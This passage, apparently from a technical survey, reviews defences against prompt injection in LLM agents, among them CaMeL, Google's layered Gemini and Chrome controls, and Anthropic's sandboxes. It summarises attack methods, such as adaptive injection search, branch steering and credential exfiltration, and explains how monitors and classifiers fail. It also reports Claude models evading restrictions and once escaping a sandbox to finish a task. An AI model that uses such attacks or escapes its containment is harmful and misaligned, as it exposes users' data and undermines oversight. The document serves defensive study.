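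A model may also write Progent's rules and widen them as the task proceeds, so an attacker can try to trick it into allowing a harmful action. The security company LaunchSafe tested this with a small open model in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack that presented the harmful action as a necessary, approved step succeeded in only 2.6%. LaunchSafe suspects that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so this was a weak test. Progent also lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

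DRIFT is more flexible. A planner sets out the expected calls, but a second model may approve departures from them, and that model can be fooled. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes another compromise, in which one agent explores untrusted material and sends short hints to a second agent that can act. The designers can limit the length of the hints but offer no formal guarantee, since even a short hint might contain an instruction.

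Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere that proposes a rule for all such systems: once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The researchers accept that agents built this way cannot solve arbitrary tasks. CaMeL applies the rule less strictly, because text in the meeting notes can still determine which file goes to Bob.

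### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two are much coarser than CaMeL because they apply to the agent's abilities as a whole, regardless of where a particular value came from. An administrator can apply either one by reading a list of tools, without changing the agent or labelling any data.

Willison's trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outward) is a test for the risk of data theft, and removing any one of the three blocks this kind of theft. The test does not cover sabotage. An agent that reads emails from strangers and can delete files may do serious damage even if it cannot send anything out.

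The Rule of Two covers more of these cases because it treats changing things and communicating externally as one ability. But the rule still allows an unsupervised agent to have two of the three abilities, such as reading web pages and posting to a company's public account, and text planted on a page could make it post something embarrassing. An agent that follows the rule can therefore still do harm, though usually less.

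Both rules are stricter than CaMeL about the request to send Bob a document. The agent reads notes that others can edit, has access to private files and sends email, so the Rule of Two requires supervision every time. CaMeL can let the email go out unsupervised if the recipient is allowed to have the file, but the company has to get its labels and policies right.

The coarse rules have a similar problem, since somebody must recognise every ability the agent has. Copilot had no tool for sending data to strangers, but in EchoLeak, displaying an image sent data to the attacker. An agent's memory can also undermine a per-session limit. Willison quotes a warning from Google that an agent may store a planted instruction as a "fact" and act on it in a later, unrelated task. The later session would then contain untrusted text even though the agent had read nothing from outside during it.

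### Text that biases a judgement

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that CaMeL and similar systems protect an agent's tool calls but not its judgement. In its example, a researcher asks an agent to review a scientific paper, and someone has added a line to the paper claiming that top experts consider it the finest work in its field. The line contains no instruction and the agent makes no forbidden tool call, but the review is more favourable than the work deserves.

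They propose four properties that a secure agent must have together, which they call intent-to-execution integrity, and rate existing defences on each.

| Property | Requirement | Rating for CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action goes back to an instruction from an authenticated user | Full |
| Data flow integrity | Data goes only where its origin permits | Full |
| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant text in outside data does not change the agent's decisions | None |
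| Tool integrity | Tools do only what their documentation describes | None |

Tool integrity matters because many agents now run add-ons written by strangers. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign that planted more than 1,000 malicious add-ons in the public collection for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. CaMeL would correctly approve a call to an image generator but could not detect that the generator also copies the user's passwords.

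For judgement integrity they give a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the outside data and J(q, d) the agent's decision. For any added text δ that makes no difference to the right answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

No current technique guarantees that a model reviewing a paper will ignore instructions in it. Software can keep a planner from seeing outside text, but a reviewer has to read the paper. Labeling data as untrusted doesn't help either, because every honest review depends on the untrusted paper, so a policy that blocked reviews derived from untrusted data would block all of them.

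Qu and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that judgement integrity is too vague. They agree that it is harder to define than the other properties, and say this is a reason to name the gap. The second is that no practical system could meet all four conditions. They reply that the conditions are a standard to measure against, as in formal verification, where people define correctness for whole programs that they cannot yet verify.

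The vagueness is a bigger problem than they acknowledge in their reply, because the formula works only if someone can separate relevant text from irrelevant text. Praise from unnamed experts is clearly irrelevant to a paper's quality, but a supplier's list of well-known customers is partly evidence and partly salesmanship, and two careful purchasing managers might weigh it differently.

CaMeL's developers had already said that the system does not aim to stop attacks that only change what an agent writes, so the criticism doesn't refute their claims. It should still worry anyone who uses CaMeL for work that is mainly judgement. The "full" rating for data flow, however, looks too high given the interpreter's known gaps.

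### Teams of agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and another sent messages. The instruction never reached the coordinator's planner, but the coordinator's program put the summary into the request for the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the request as coming from a trusted user and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

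Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that a team of two or more agents loses control-flow integrity if any tool returns untrusted data and the agents can include a tool's results in requests to each other. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and the data from tools. The receiving agent's planner receives only the instruction, while the data is passed in variables that the planner cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

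Averaged over five models, attacks on an AgentDojo variant for teams of agents succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence, so the proof is better evidence for the remedy than these rates. Multi-CaMeL reduced task success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points.

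### Computer use

An agent that operates a computer through screenshots is harder to protect, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write the whole program in advance, with branches for situations such as a missing window or a cookie notice. At each point, a quarantined model identifies what is on the screen and returns the coordinates of the button to click. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches.

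They tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of the 109 automatically checked tasks in the set for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent solved 62 in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. With the small open model UI-TARS, it scored 29.0% across all tasks within three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the undefended model. On first attempts alone, with the 30 tasks that OSWorld passes by default treated the same way, the protected agent's score is about 22%, so the improvement depends on the extra attempts.

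Planted text could not add actions to the program, but an attacker could still influence which branch ran. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack, and asking a second model for its opinion did not stop it reliably either.

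CaMeL's policies would be little help here. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might close a window or confirm a payment, so Foerster and colleagues left policies out. They also tried a version based on FIDES, which solved about as many tasks. Its token overhead was 29.6 times, compared with 1.88 times for the CaMeL version, because the planner had to reread the history at every step.

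### Adapting CaMeL for companies

Tallam and Miller propose changes that would make CaMeL easier to run in a company. Low-risk reading would need only a basic check, changes within the user's own files would need a quick confirmation, and irreversible actions such as payments would need full checks and stronger approval. They also propose reusing programs for common requests, so the planner does not have to write a new one each time. These ideas address real problems, but Tallam and Miller give no benchmark results for CaMeL with the changes.

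To use CaMeL, a company must also rebuild its agent around the interpreter and write a policy for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of programming interfaces to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. FIDES likewise requires a new planner. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* notes that the deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted. If a developer connects a new mail tool and forgets to label its output, the planner will treat strangers' emails as trusted.

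## Google's layered defences for Gemini and Chrome

In Chrome, Google's browsing agent uses a Gemini model that reads web pages and chooses each action partly from what it has just read, so planted text can reach the model that plans. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) accepts that this makes the model inherently vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, and describes the checks that Chrome's security team put around it. Some of these checks borrow from CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind built, although the agent itself works differently. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) covers an overlapping set of defences in the Gemini app and in Workspace, Google's office programs.

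### From a web page to an action

Suppose the purchasing manager asks Chrome's agent to order printer paper from a supplier's site. A product review there contains a planted instruction to open the company's webmail and copy messages into a form on another site. The defences apply to the review in roughly this order, though Chrome and the Gemini app don't share all of them.

1. A classifier, part of the monitoring layer, scans the page for planted instructions. In Chrome it runs while the planning model is already working, and it blocks actions based on content it has flagged. In Workspace it filters out a flagged email or file before Gemini answers.
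2. Reminders in the prompt tell the model to keep to the user's task and ignore instructions in outside text. Chrome uses Spotlighting for this. The reminders belong to the instruction layer and accompany every page, so they still apply if the classifier misses the review.
3. The model reads the review. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks, so the model may recognise the instruction and simply carry on ordering paper. This training is also part of the instruction layer, and it can help with attacks that a short reminder doesn't anticipate.
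4. If the model obeys the review anyway, ordinary software restricts the web addresses it can use to carry data out. Chrome's agent may open an address that the model has written only if the address is known and public. The Gemini app doesn't display images from external addresses, which closes the route that EchoLeak used, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers suspicious. These are boundary controls.
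5. Chrome also limits the sites on which the agent may click and type. This covers theft through a form, which a rule about addresses would miss. Webmail has nothing to do with buying paper, so Chrome should refuse to open it.
6. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the manager's request and vetoes those that don't serve it. It can catch a harmful action on a permitted site, such as closing the company's account with the supplier. Like any model that judges actions, it belongs to the monitoring layer.
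7. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message. The manager may notice a wrong quantity or delivery address that looked reasonable to the critic.

Some of these confirmations are more certain to happen than others. Chrome checks sites against a fixed list of sensitive ones, including banking and medical sites, and the model never has direct access to stored passwords. But Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, and Google is still improving the classifiers that recognise such moments.

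The site limits are also only partly deterministic. Software enforces them, but a variant of the critic decides whether a new site is relevant to the task. That model doesn't see web content, so the attacker can't address it directly through the review, but it can still misjudge a site. The limits also allow data to flow to any site where the agent may type. If the attacker used the planted review to make the agent paste the messages into another review on the same supplier's site, the limits would allow it, and the attacker could read the messages there.

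*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine for Workspace's deterministic rules. Staff can change the rules for tools and links, or block a newly reported text pattern, without waiting to retrain a model. Blocking a pattern is a quick fix for one attack, but an attacker may get around it by rewording the text.

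### Tests of eight defences on Gemini 2.0

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured how well several of these ideas work on Gemini without the other safeguards in Google's products. They wrote synthetic conversations in which a user had mentioned a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation containing planted text. The attack succeeded if Gemini made a tool call that sent the secret to the attacker.

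The attacker knew neither the secret nor the rest of the conversation, so a single text had to work in as many conversations as possible. If u is the user's request, d the private data and M the model, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

where A is 1 if the model's output contains a tool call that delivers d to the attacker and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over possible requests and secrets. Three programs searched for such texts on one set of conversations, and the team then tested the results on 500 others. Actor-Critic has one model propose texts and another suggest improvements. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that help. TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, refines texts without seeing the target's internal probabilities.

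In every setting, at least one program succeeded against Gemini 2.0 without defences in more than 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful text cost less than $10. The team then tried eight defences in one setting, the theft of a passport number through a calendar invitation. The table gives the success rate of the best of the three programs. The static test used texts that the programs had optimised against the undefended model.

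| Defence | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks placed before the outside text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the outside text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning placed after the outside text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for unnatural strings of words | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| The same model checks for an injection | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the outside text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
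| Classifier that sees only the user's request and the model's response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adaptive attacks did worse than static ones against two of the filters. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model's responses can be a poor guide for the attacking program even when the model is still easy to fool. An attacker can use either method, so the higher of the two success rates is the better estimate of each defence's weakness. By that measure, only the warning and the last classifier remained effective.

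The warning's position seems to matter a great deal. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, the team put a description of prompt injection in the system instructions, and 98.2% of attacks succeeded. When they moved the description to after the email, 63.4% succeeded. Placing examples of attacks there reduced the rate further but also made ordinary summaries worse. Because the warning includes an instruction not to reveal private information, Gemini might also refuse when a user wants it to send a passport number to a travel agent.

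Spotlighting, which Chrome uses, did badly here, although it had cut the success rate of static attacks to 3% or less on Gemini 1.5 Flash in a similar email test. A good result on one version of a model is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will work on the next. Shi and colleagues found that their form of Spotlighting works mainly by breaking up words, so they expect it to be weak against attacks in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry a word's meaning.

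### What training added

To train Gemini 2.5, the team used the attack programs to produce thousands of successful planted texts. They paired these with safe responses, in which the model did only the user's task, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They also used reinforcement learning. The training included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Adaptive attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
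|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by an average of 47 percentage points, and the team found no unacceptable loss of usefulness. But TAP attacks through the calendar tool still succeeded almost every time. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more responsive to attacks in natural language, which offset some of the benefit of training. A static test would have missed this, because the success rate on 1,799 prompts with planted texts written for Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%.

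The team then added the warning to the trained model. In the calendar setting, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against training alone, 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 with the warning, and 6.2% against the two defences together. Nearly all of the reduction came from the warning, although the team presents the result as evidence for defence in depth. Both defences also belong to the instruction layer, so the experiment does not test what the other layers add. The team cautions that the warning and the classifiers probably fit this simple setting too closely, since each attack needed only one extra tool call.

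Gemini 2.5 also did poorly in the public contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8.5% of attack attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, the highest rate among the 13 models. The lowest was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5. Kurakin and colleagues found that Google's newer models resist those particular attacks much better.

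### What the critic can and cannot judge

The best of the eight defences works much like Chrome's critic. It never sees the outside text, so that text can't manipulate it, and it only has to decide whether an action fits the user's request. For example, it can easily spot the mismatch when a user asks for a summary and the model tries to send an email.

Shi and colleagues expect the method to fail when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. If a user asks the agent to forward work emails to a work account, planted text might change only the address, and forwarding would still look right. In the printer paper example, a review might persuade the agent to choose an overpriced product, and the critic could approve the purchase because the manager did ask for paper.

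An attacker may also reach such a checker indirectly, by fooling the model into writing text that fools the checker too. Chrome's critic sees only metadata about each action, which narrows this route, but how much depends on what the metadata includes. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, writes that the critic vetoes an action "instantly" if an injection tries to hijack the agent. That claim is too strong for a model making a judgement. Parker describes the critic more modestly as an extra layer. Neither source gives the critic's miss rate or false alarm rate.

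### How much an alarm means

Planted instructions are rare, so most of the text that even an accurate classifier flags will be harmless. If 100 out of a million documents carry an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 0.5% of clean documents will flag 95 attacks and about 5,000 clean documents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

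Only 95 of about 5,095 alarms are real, or 1.9%. In general, if a share b of documents carries an attack, and the detector catches a share r of attacks and flags a share f of clean documents, the share of alarms that are real is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

For half the alarms to be real, this detector could flag only about one clean document in 10,500.

Whether automatic blocking makes sense depends on what the software blocks. Deleting the flagged documents would destroy about 53 clean ones for every attack it stopped. Leaving a flagged email out of a summary does less harm, because the user can still open it. Chrome's classifier blocks only actions, so a false alarm might interrupt an order for paper, but the user can still read the page.

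At these rates, someone whose assistant reads 1,000 documents a month would see about 60 false warnings a year and one real one. Google's assistants notify users when a defence activates. In one of Google's examples, Gemini in Docs withholds its summary of a file and shows a yellow banner with a link to an explanation. If nearly all such banners were false alarms, many people would quickly learn to ignore them.

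At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would need about 425 hours to check the alarms from the million documents, or four and a half hours for each attack found. They could work more efficiently by first reviewing alarms that coincide with a risky action, such as an attempt to send a file to a new address. This would leave far fewer alarms to review, because most false alarms involve documents that the assistant only summarises, but it would also leave out attacks that only distort a summary.

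The real numbers may be less favourable than those in this example. Shi and colleagues ran one classifier on spam emails that contained no injections, and it flagged 31.1% of cases with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 82.1% with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They attribute this to the underlying model, which was trained to detect harmful content in general. When Gemini 1.5 checked for injections itself, the false alarm rates were 2% and 0%, but even 2% would mean 20,000 false alarms in a million documents.

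When attacks are rarer, a smaller share of alarms is real. If 10 documents in a million contained an attack, about one in 530 of the example detector's alarms would be real. When Google searched an archive of the public web for injections, the first results included an overwhelming number of false positives, many of them research papers and security articles about prompt injection. SecurityWeek reports that Google used Gemini and human reviewers to filter these out. Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to influence search results, though Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

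An average over the whole web is a poor estimate for a person whom attackers have singled out. If one in 100 of the purchasing manager's emails carried an attack, about two in three of the example detector's alarms would be real. But attackers who target one person may also test their emails against the detector first. It would then catch fewer attacks while raising just as many false alarms.

Willison, commenting on Google's tests of Gemini, considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks effectively worthless. He is right if the filter is the only thing protecting a secret. But if false alarms do little harm, a filter can still remove crude attacks, which are most of the attacks Google found on the web, and leave fewer for the other defences.

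### Defences that can fail together

A second detector with the same rates would reduce the 5,000 false alarms to 25 and still catch 90 of the 100 attacks, provided its errors were independent of the first detector's. But an article about prompt injection is likely to set off both detectors, and an attack written as an ordinary office note may get past both.

Google's methods make its defences likely to miss some of the same attacks. Gavish describes a single catalogue of known attacks, which Google's staff compile from their own testing, reports by outside researchers and public disclosures. Software expands it into synthetic variants. Google uses this material to retrain classifiers, refine the prompts of model-based defences, train Gemini and measure whether the defences have improved. An attack that is missing from the catalogue, or that differs too much from the variants, could therefore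 get past the classifier, the reminders and the model, and the evaluation would not reveal it. Google keeps separate data for training and validation, but that doesn't help if both lack the same kind of attack.

Filtering Gemini 2.5's training data created a similar link. Shi and colleagues used the classifier that compares actions with requests to filter the model's example responses. If the classifier accepted a harmful action because it looked plausible, the example could have entered the training set as correct behaviour, and the trained model might then have the same blind spot.

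Chrome's planner and critic are both Gemini models, and a variant of the critic decides which sites are relevant. Keeping the critic away from web content protects it, because text that fools the planner never reaches the critic in full. But isolation doesn't improve the critic's judgement. If Gemini models tend to treat an action as a normal part of shopping, the planner may propose it and the critic may approve it for the same reason.

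Using another company's model as the critic would help only to a limited extent. Dziemian and colleagues identified attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. According to *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks that an automated attacker had refined against GPT-5.1 transferred more strongly to Gemini 3 Pro than to OpenAI's own models. Many of these attacks imitated sources that agents tend to defer to, such as technical documentation and compliance policies. Models do differ, however, and 95 attacks from the contest worked on the open-weight model Qwen but on none of the closed models.

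No model decides whether the restrictions on addresses, external images and saved passwords apply, so they don't share these weaknesses. They could fail together only through a mistake in the software or the rules, as Copilot's restrictions did.

### What outside researchers have found

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browsing agents in January and February 2026, including Gemini in Chrome. The same-origin policy is a basic browser security rule that stops one site from reading or controlling another's content, even when both appear on the same page. For example, it stops an advertisement from reading the page around it. An agent that can read both sites and type into either could copy text from one to the other on an attacker's behalf.

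Gemini in Chrome read embedded content from other sites and could enter text when the user asked. This fits Parker's account of the launch version, which tracked only the sites where the agent could act. The full design would also hide content from irrelevant sites. Chrome's agent refused the simple planted instruction that the researchers tried, so they did not complete a theft there, though they did on OpenAI's Atlas browser. They argue that in such agents, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

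They also describe an attack that needs no planted instruction. Gemini in Chrome can use earlier chats when it answers in another tab. If a user once asked it about a fake bank site, it might later give the fake site's phone number as the bank's. The critic and the site limits would have nothing to check, because the agent takes no action.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner rank Chrome's agent among the more powerful and riskier ones, and advise caution with all of them. Google acknowledged their report. Since then, Berschadski has described further controls for companies, including inspection of the data that agents move and a rule that an agent has no more access than the employee using it. That rule would not protect the purchasing manager's webmail, because the manager is entitled to read it.

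In August 2026 the security company Zenity presented attacks on five browsing agents, including Gemini in Chrome, that required no click from the user. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* lists information theft and account takeover among the possible results across the five agents. Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, argues that these browsers rely mainly on safety training. That is unfair to Chrome, which on paper has several controls outside the model. But he also notes that Gemini can freely reach services running on the user's own computer, and limiting which websites an agent may visit is of little use if the limit doesn't cover those services.

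Other attacks start inside the browser. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome's Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* describes a flaw that let a malicious browser extension with only basic permissions hijack Chrome's Gemini panel and reach the camera, microphone and private files. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a later method that extensions could use to manipulate agents in Chrome and several other browsers. WebMCP, a system that lets websites offer tools to agents, may open another route for attacks. *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* (Montti, 2026) reports that Chrome's guidance warns developers about manipulation through such tools.

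Chrome's critic depends on receiving the user's actual request. If an extension alters that request, the critic will compare each action with the attacker's goal and approve the ones that serve it.

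## Isolation in Anthropic's agent products

A limit on which files and networks an agent can reach works the same way no matter who wrote the request, unlike Chrome's critic. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, builds its agent products around such limits. Its *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three designs and several ways they failed.

Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage a failure could do, which the company calls the "blast radius". Training has made failures less likely, but agents now have more access, so a failure can do more damage. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

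One way to limit the damage an agent can do is to have a person approve each action. The other is to run the agent in an environment where it can't reach the things it could damage most. Isolation also helps when there is no attacker, because Claude models sometimes work around restrictions to finish a task. But sandboxes also have flaws, and Claude models have escaped from one to finish a task.

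### Three environments

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What the code can reach | Who must judge commands | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Material in the conversation, and the network if allowed | Nobody | No lasting workspace |
| Claude Code | Sandbox on the developer's computer | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing, approved domains | The developer, for anything outside the sandbox | Reliance on the developer's attention |
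| Claude Cowork, original design | Virtual machine on an office worker's computer | Folders the user has chosen, approved domains | Nobody | Slow start, and no view inside for security software |

In claude.ai, the chat product, Claude can write and run code, for instance to turn a table of figures into a spreadsheet. The code runs in a container, an isolated environment on a server. gVisor, an established isolation program, separates the code from the server's operating system. This mainly protects Anthropic's servers, and customers from one another. Users don't have to judge whether commands are safe for their computers, because the code can't access them. But Claude also can't edit files where the user keeps them, and the container's files last only for the session.

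The container can still leak whatever the user brings into the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, individual plans have network access on so that Claude can install software packages, while new Enterprise customers start with it off. Turning it off removes the risk of a leak only from the container, though the company writes that it removes the risk entirely. Claude can still communicate with any outside services the user has connected, whatever the setting.

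Claude Code, the programming agent, runs on the developer's own computer and needs access to files, the command line and usually the network to be of much use. At launch, Claude could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Asking was reasonable because developers can usually understand the commands. Anthropic later added a sandbox built on isolation features of macOS and Linux. Commands in the sandbox run without approval, but they can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved domains.

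Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why the sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any secret it can read, and without the file limit, it could regain network access by altering system files.

The sandbox adds little delay, but it is fairly permissive. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands can read nearly every file on the computer by default. The limits don't cover Claude's built-in file tools, which follow the ordinary permission rules. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the developer for permission to run it outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without it. Companies can turn off both exceptions.

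Claude Cowork does office work, and Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* puts software development at less than 10% of its use. Many of its users couldn't judge whether a command was safe, so the limits have to work without their help. The original version ran the whole agent on the user's computer inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The agent could see the folder the user had chosen and Claude's own settings folder, but nothing else on the computer. Credentials stayed outside the virtual machine.

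In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a planted instruction or a careless click can cause a command to run outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork had no program that could make such exceptions.

This strict design proved impractical because Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user fix the problem. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main loop, in which the model chooses each step, out of the virtual machine and left only code execution inside. It also moved out locally installed tools, which now run like any other program on the computer.

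Anthropic considers the security impact of moving the loop minimal because the virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs. That seems a little optimistic, since newly written code has replaced the virtual machine as the barrier for the agent's file reads, file changes and web requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, these actions run directly on the user's computer in this version, and Cowork's own permission software decides which to allow.

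By October 2026 the design had changed again. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, Cowork now runs by default on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary sandbox for each session, and only existing desktop installations still use the local virtual machine. The sandbox can reach the user's files through the desktop app, which must be online and gives access only to folders the user has connected. This makes Cowork more like claude.ai, but with a link to the user's computer.

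### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic noticed within weeks of the launch that users were paying less attention to them. The acceptance rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most prompts concern something harmless and a careful developer would accept most of them too.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a more convincing experiment, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do programming work in a prepared environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though accepting it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

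The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage than a real developer would. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not what for. Even at the start, they missed about five in six dangerous commands, while Aljumaily and colleagues assumed a fresh reviewer would miss one in ten.

Users do pay attention to some approval requests. By August the acceptance rate for permission prompts had reached 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. A plan is a single request about work the developer cares about, whereas a long session may produce dozens of prompts about individual commands. Experienced users approve commands automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can catch an agent that is visibly going wrong, but it comes too late for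 a command that does immediate damage.

The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, so a developer who would have seen 50 prompts sees eight. Based on the experiment, this developer might catch 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. That is still poor, so fewer prompts can't be the sandbox's main contribution to safety.

The sandbox helps mainly by making some commands harmless whether or not anybody reads them. Suppose planted text makes the agent try to run a command that deletes the developer's personal files. If the only safeguard is an approval prompt, the developer has to notice which folder the command names. In the sandbox, the operating system refuses the deletion because the folder is outside the project. It refuses every time, so the attacker gains nothing by wearing the developer down with repeated requests. Anthropic's documentation distinguishes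 permissions, which decide whether an action runs, from isolation, which limits what the action can reach once it runs.

A sandbox can replace the user's attention only for harm that would cross its boundary. Inside it, the agent can still delete the project's own files or add a security flaw to the code, so somebody has to review that work. Outside such boundaries, Anthropic increasingly relies on auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier caught about 83% of a set of only 52 overeager actions, meaning actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an August demonstration in which auto mode let an attack through and, in a few runs, then blocked the agent's attempt to clean up.

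### Settings that took effect before consent

When a developer first opens a project in Claude Code, the program asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws that let code in the project run before the developer answered. A project can include Claude Code settings with commands that run automatically. The program read these settings as it started, so a developer who only wanted to inspect a stranger's code could end up running it.

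*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, describes flaws of this kind that attackers could also use to steal the keys that customers' programs use to access Claude. NIST's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists one of the flaws with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10.

The boundary layer failed here because the trust question came too late to hold back the project's settings, as it was supposed to. The model was not involved, so even one that ignored every planted instruction would have made no difference. A second boundary, such as a container or virtual machine around the whole of Claude Code, could have limited the damage by confining the commands that project settings trigger. The command sandbox would not have been enough, because those commands run outside it.

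Anthropic fixed the problem by reading project settings only after the developer accepts the folder. It advises other developers to treat anything a program loads from the local disk at startup as they would a request from the internet.

The repaired check still depends on a person's answer, and people who accept nearly every other prompt may accept this one too. Anthropic's *How we approach security* notes that Claude Code skips this prompt when it runs non-interactively, as in automated jobs, so an outer container matters more there.

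A sandboxed session that can write to Claude Code's configuration files can leave settings there that run outside the sandbox at the next launch. The documentation therefore recommends blocking writes to those files.

### A harmful request from the user

In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's own staff by emailing an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among routine setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send stored cloud credentials to an outside server. The employee ran it, and when the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs.

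The trick worked in 24 of 25 trials, so the first success was not a fluke. But all the trials used the same prompt, so this is not the success rate of such tricks in general. The low attack success rates that Anthropic reports for planted instructions don't apply here, because the instruction came from the user, and Claude's training to put users first helped the attacker.

The instruction layer therefore failed even though it worked roughly as its developers intended. The monitoring layer had little to detect, because Anthropic's classifiers mainly flag actions that depart from the user's wishes. The company adds that a human contractor would have followed the same script. That is plausible, though a careful contractor might have asked why setting up a project required sending out credentials.

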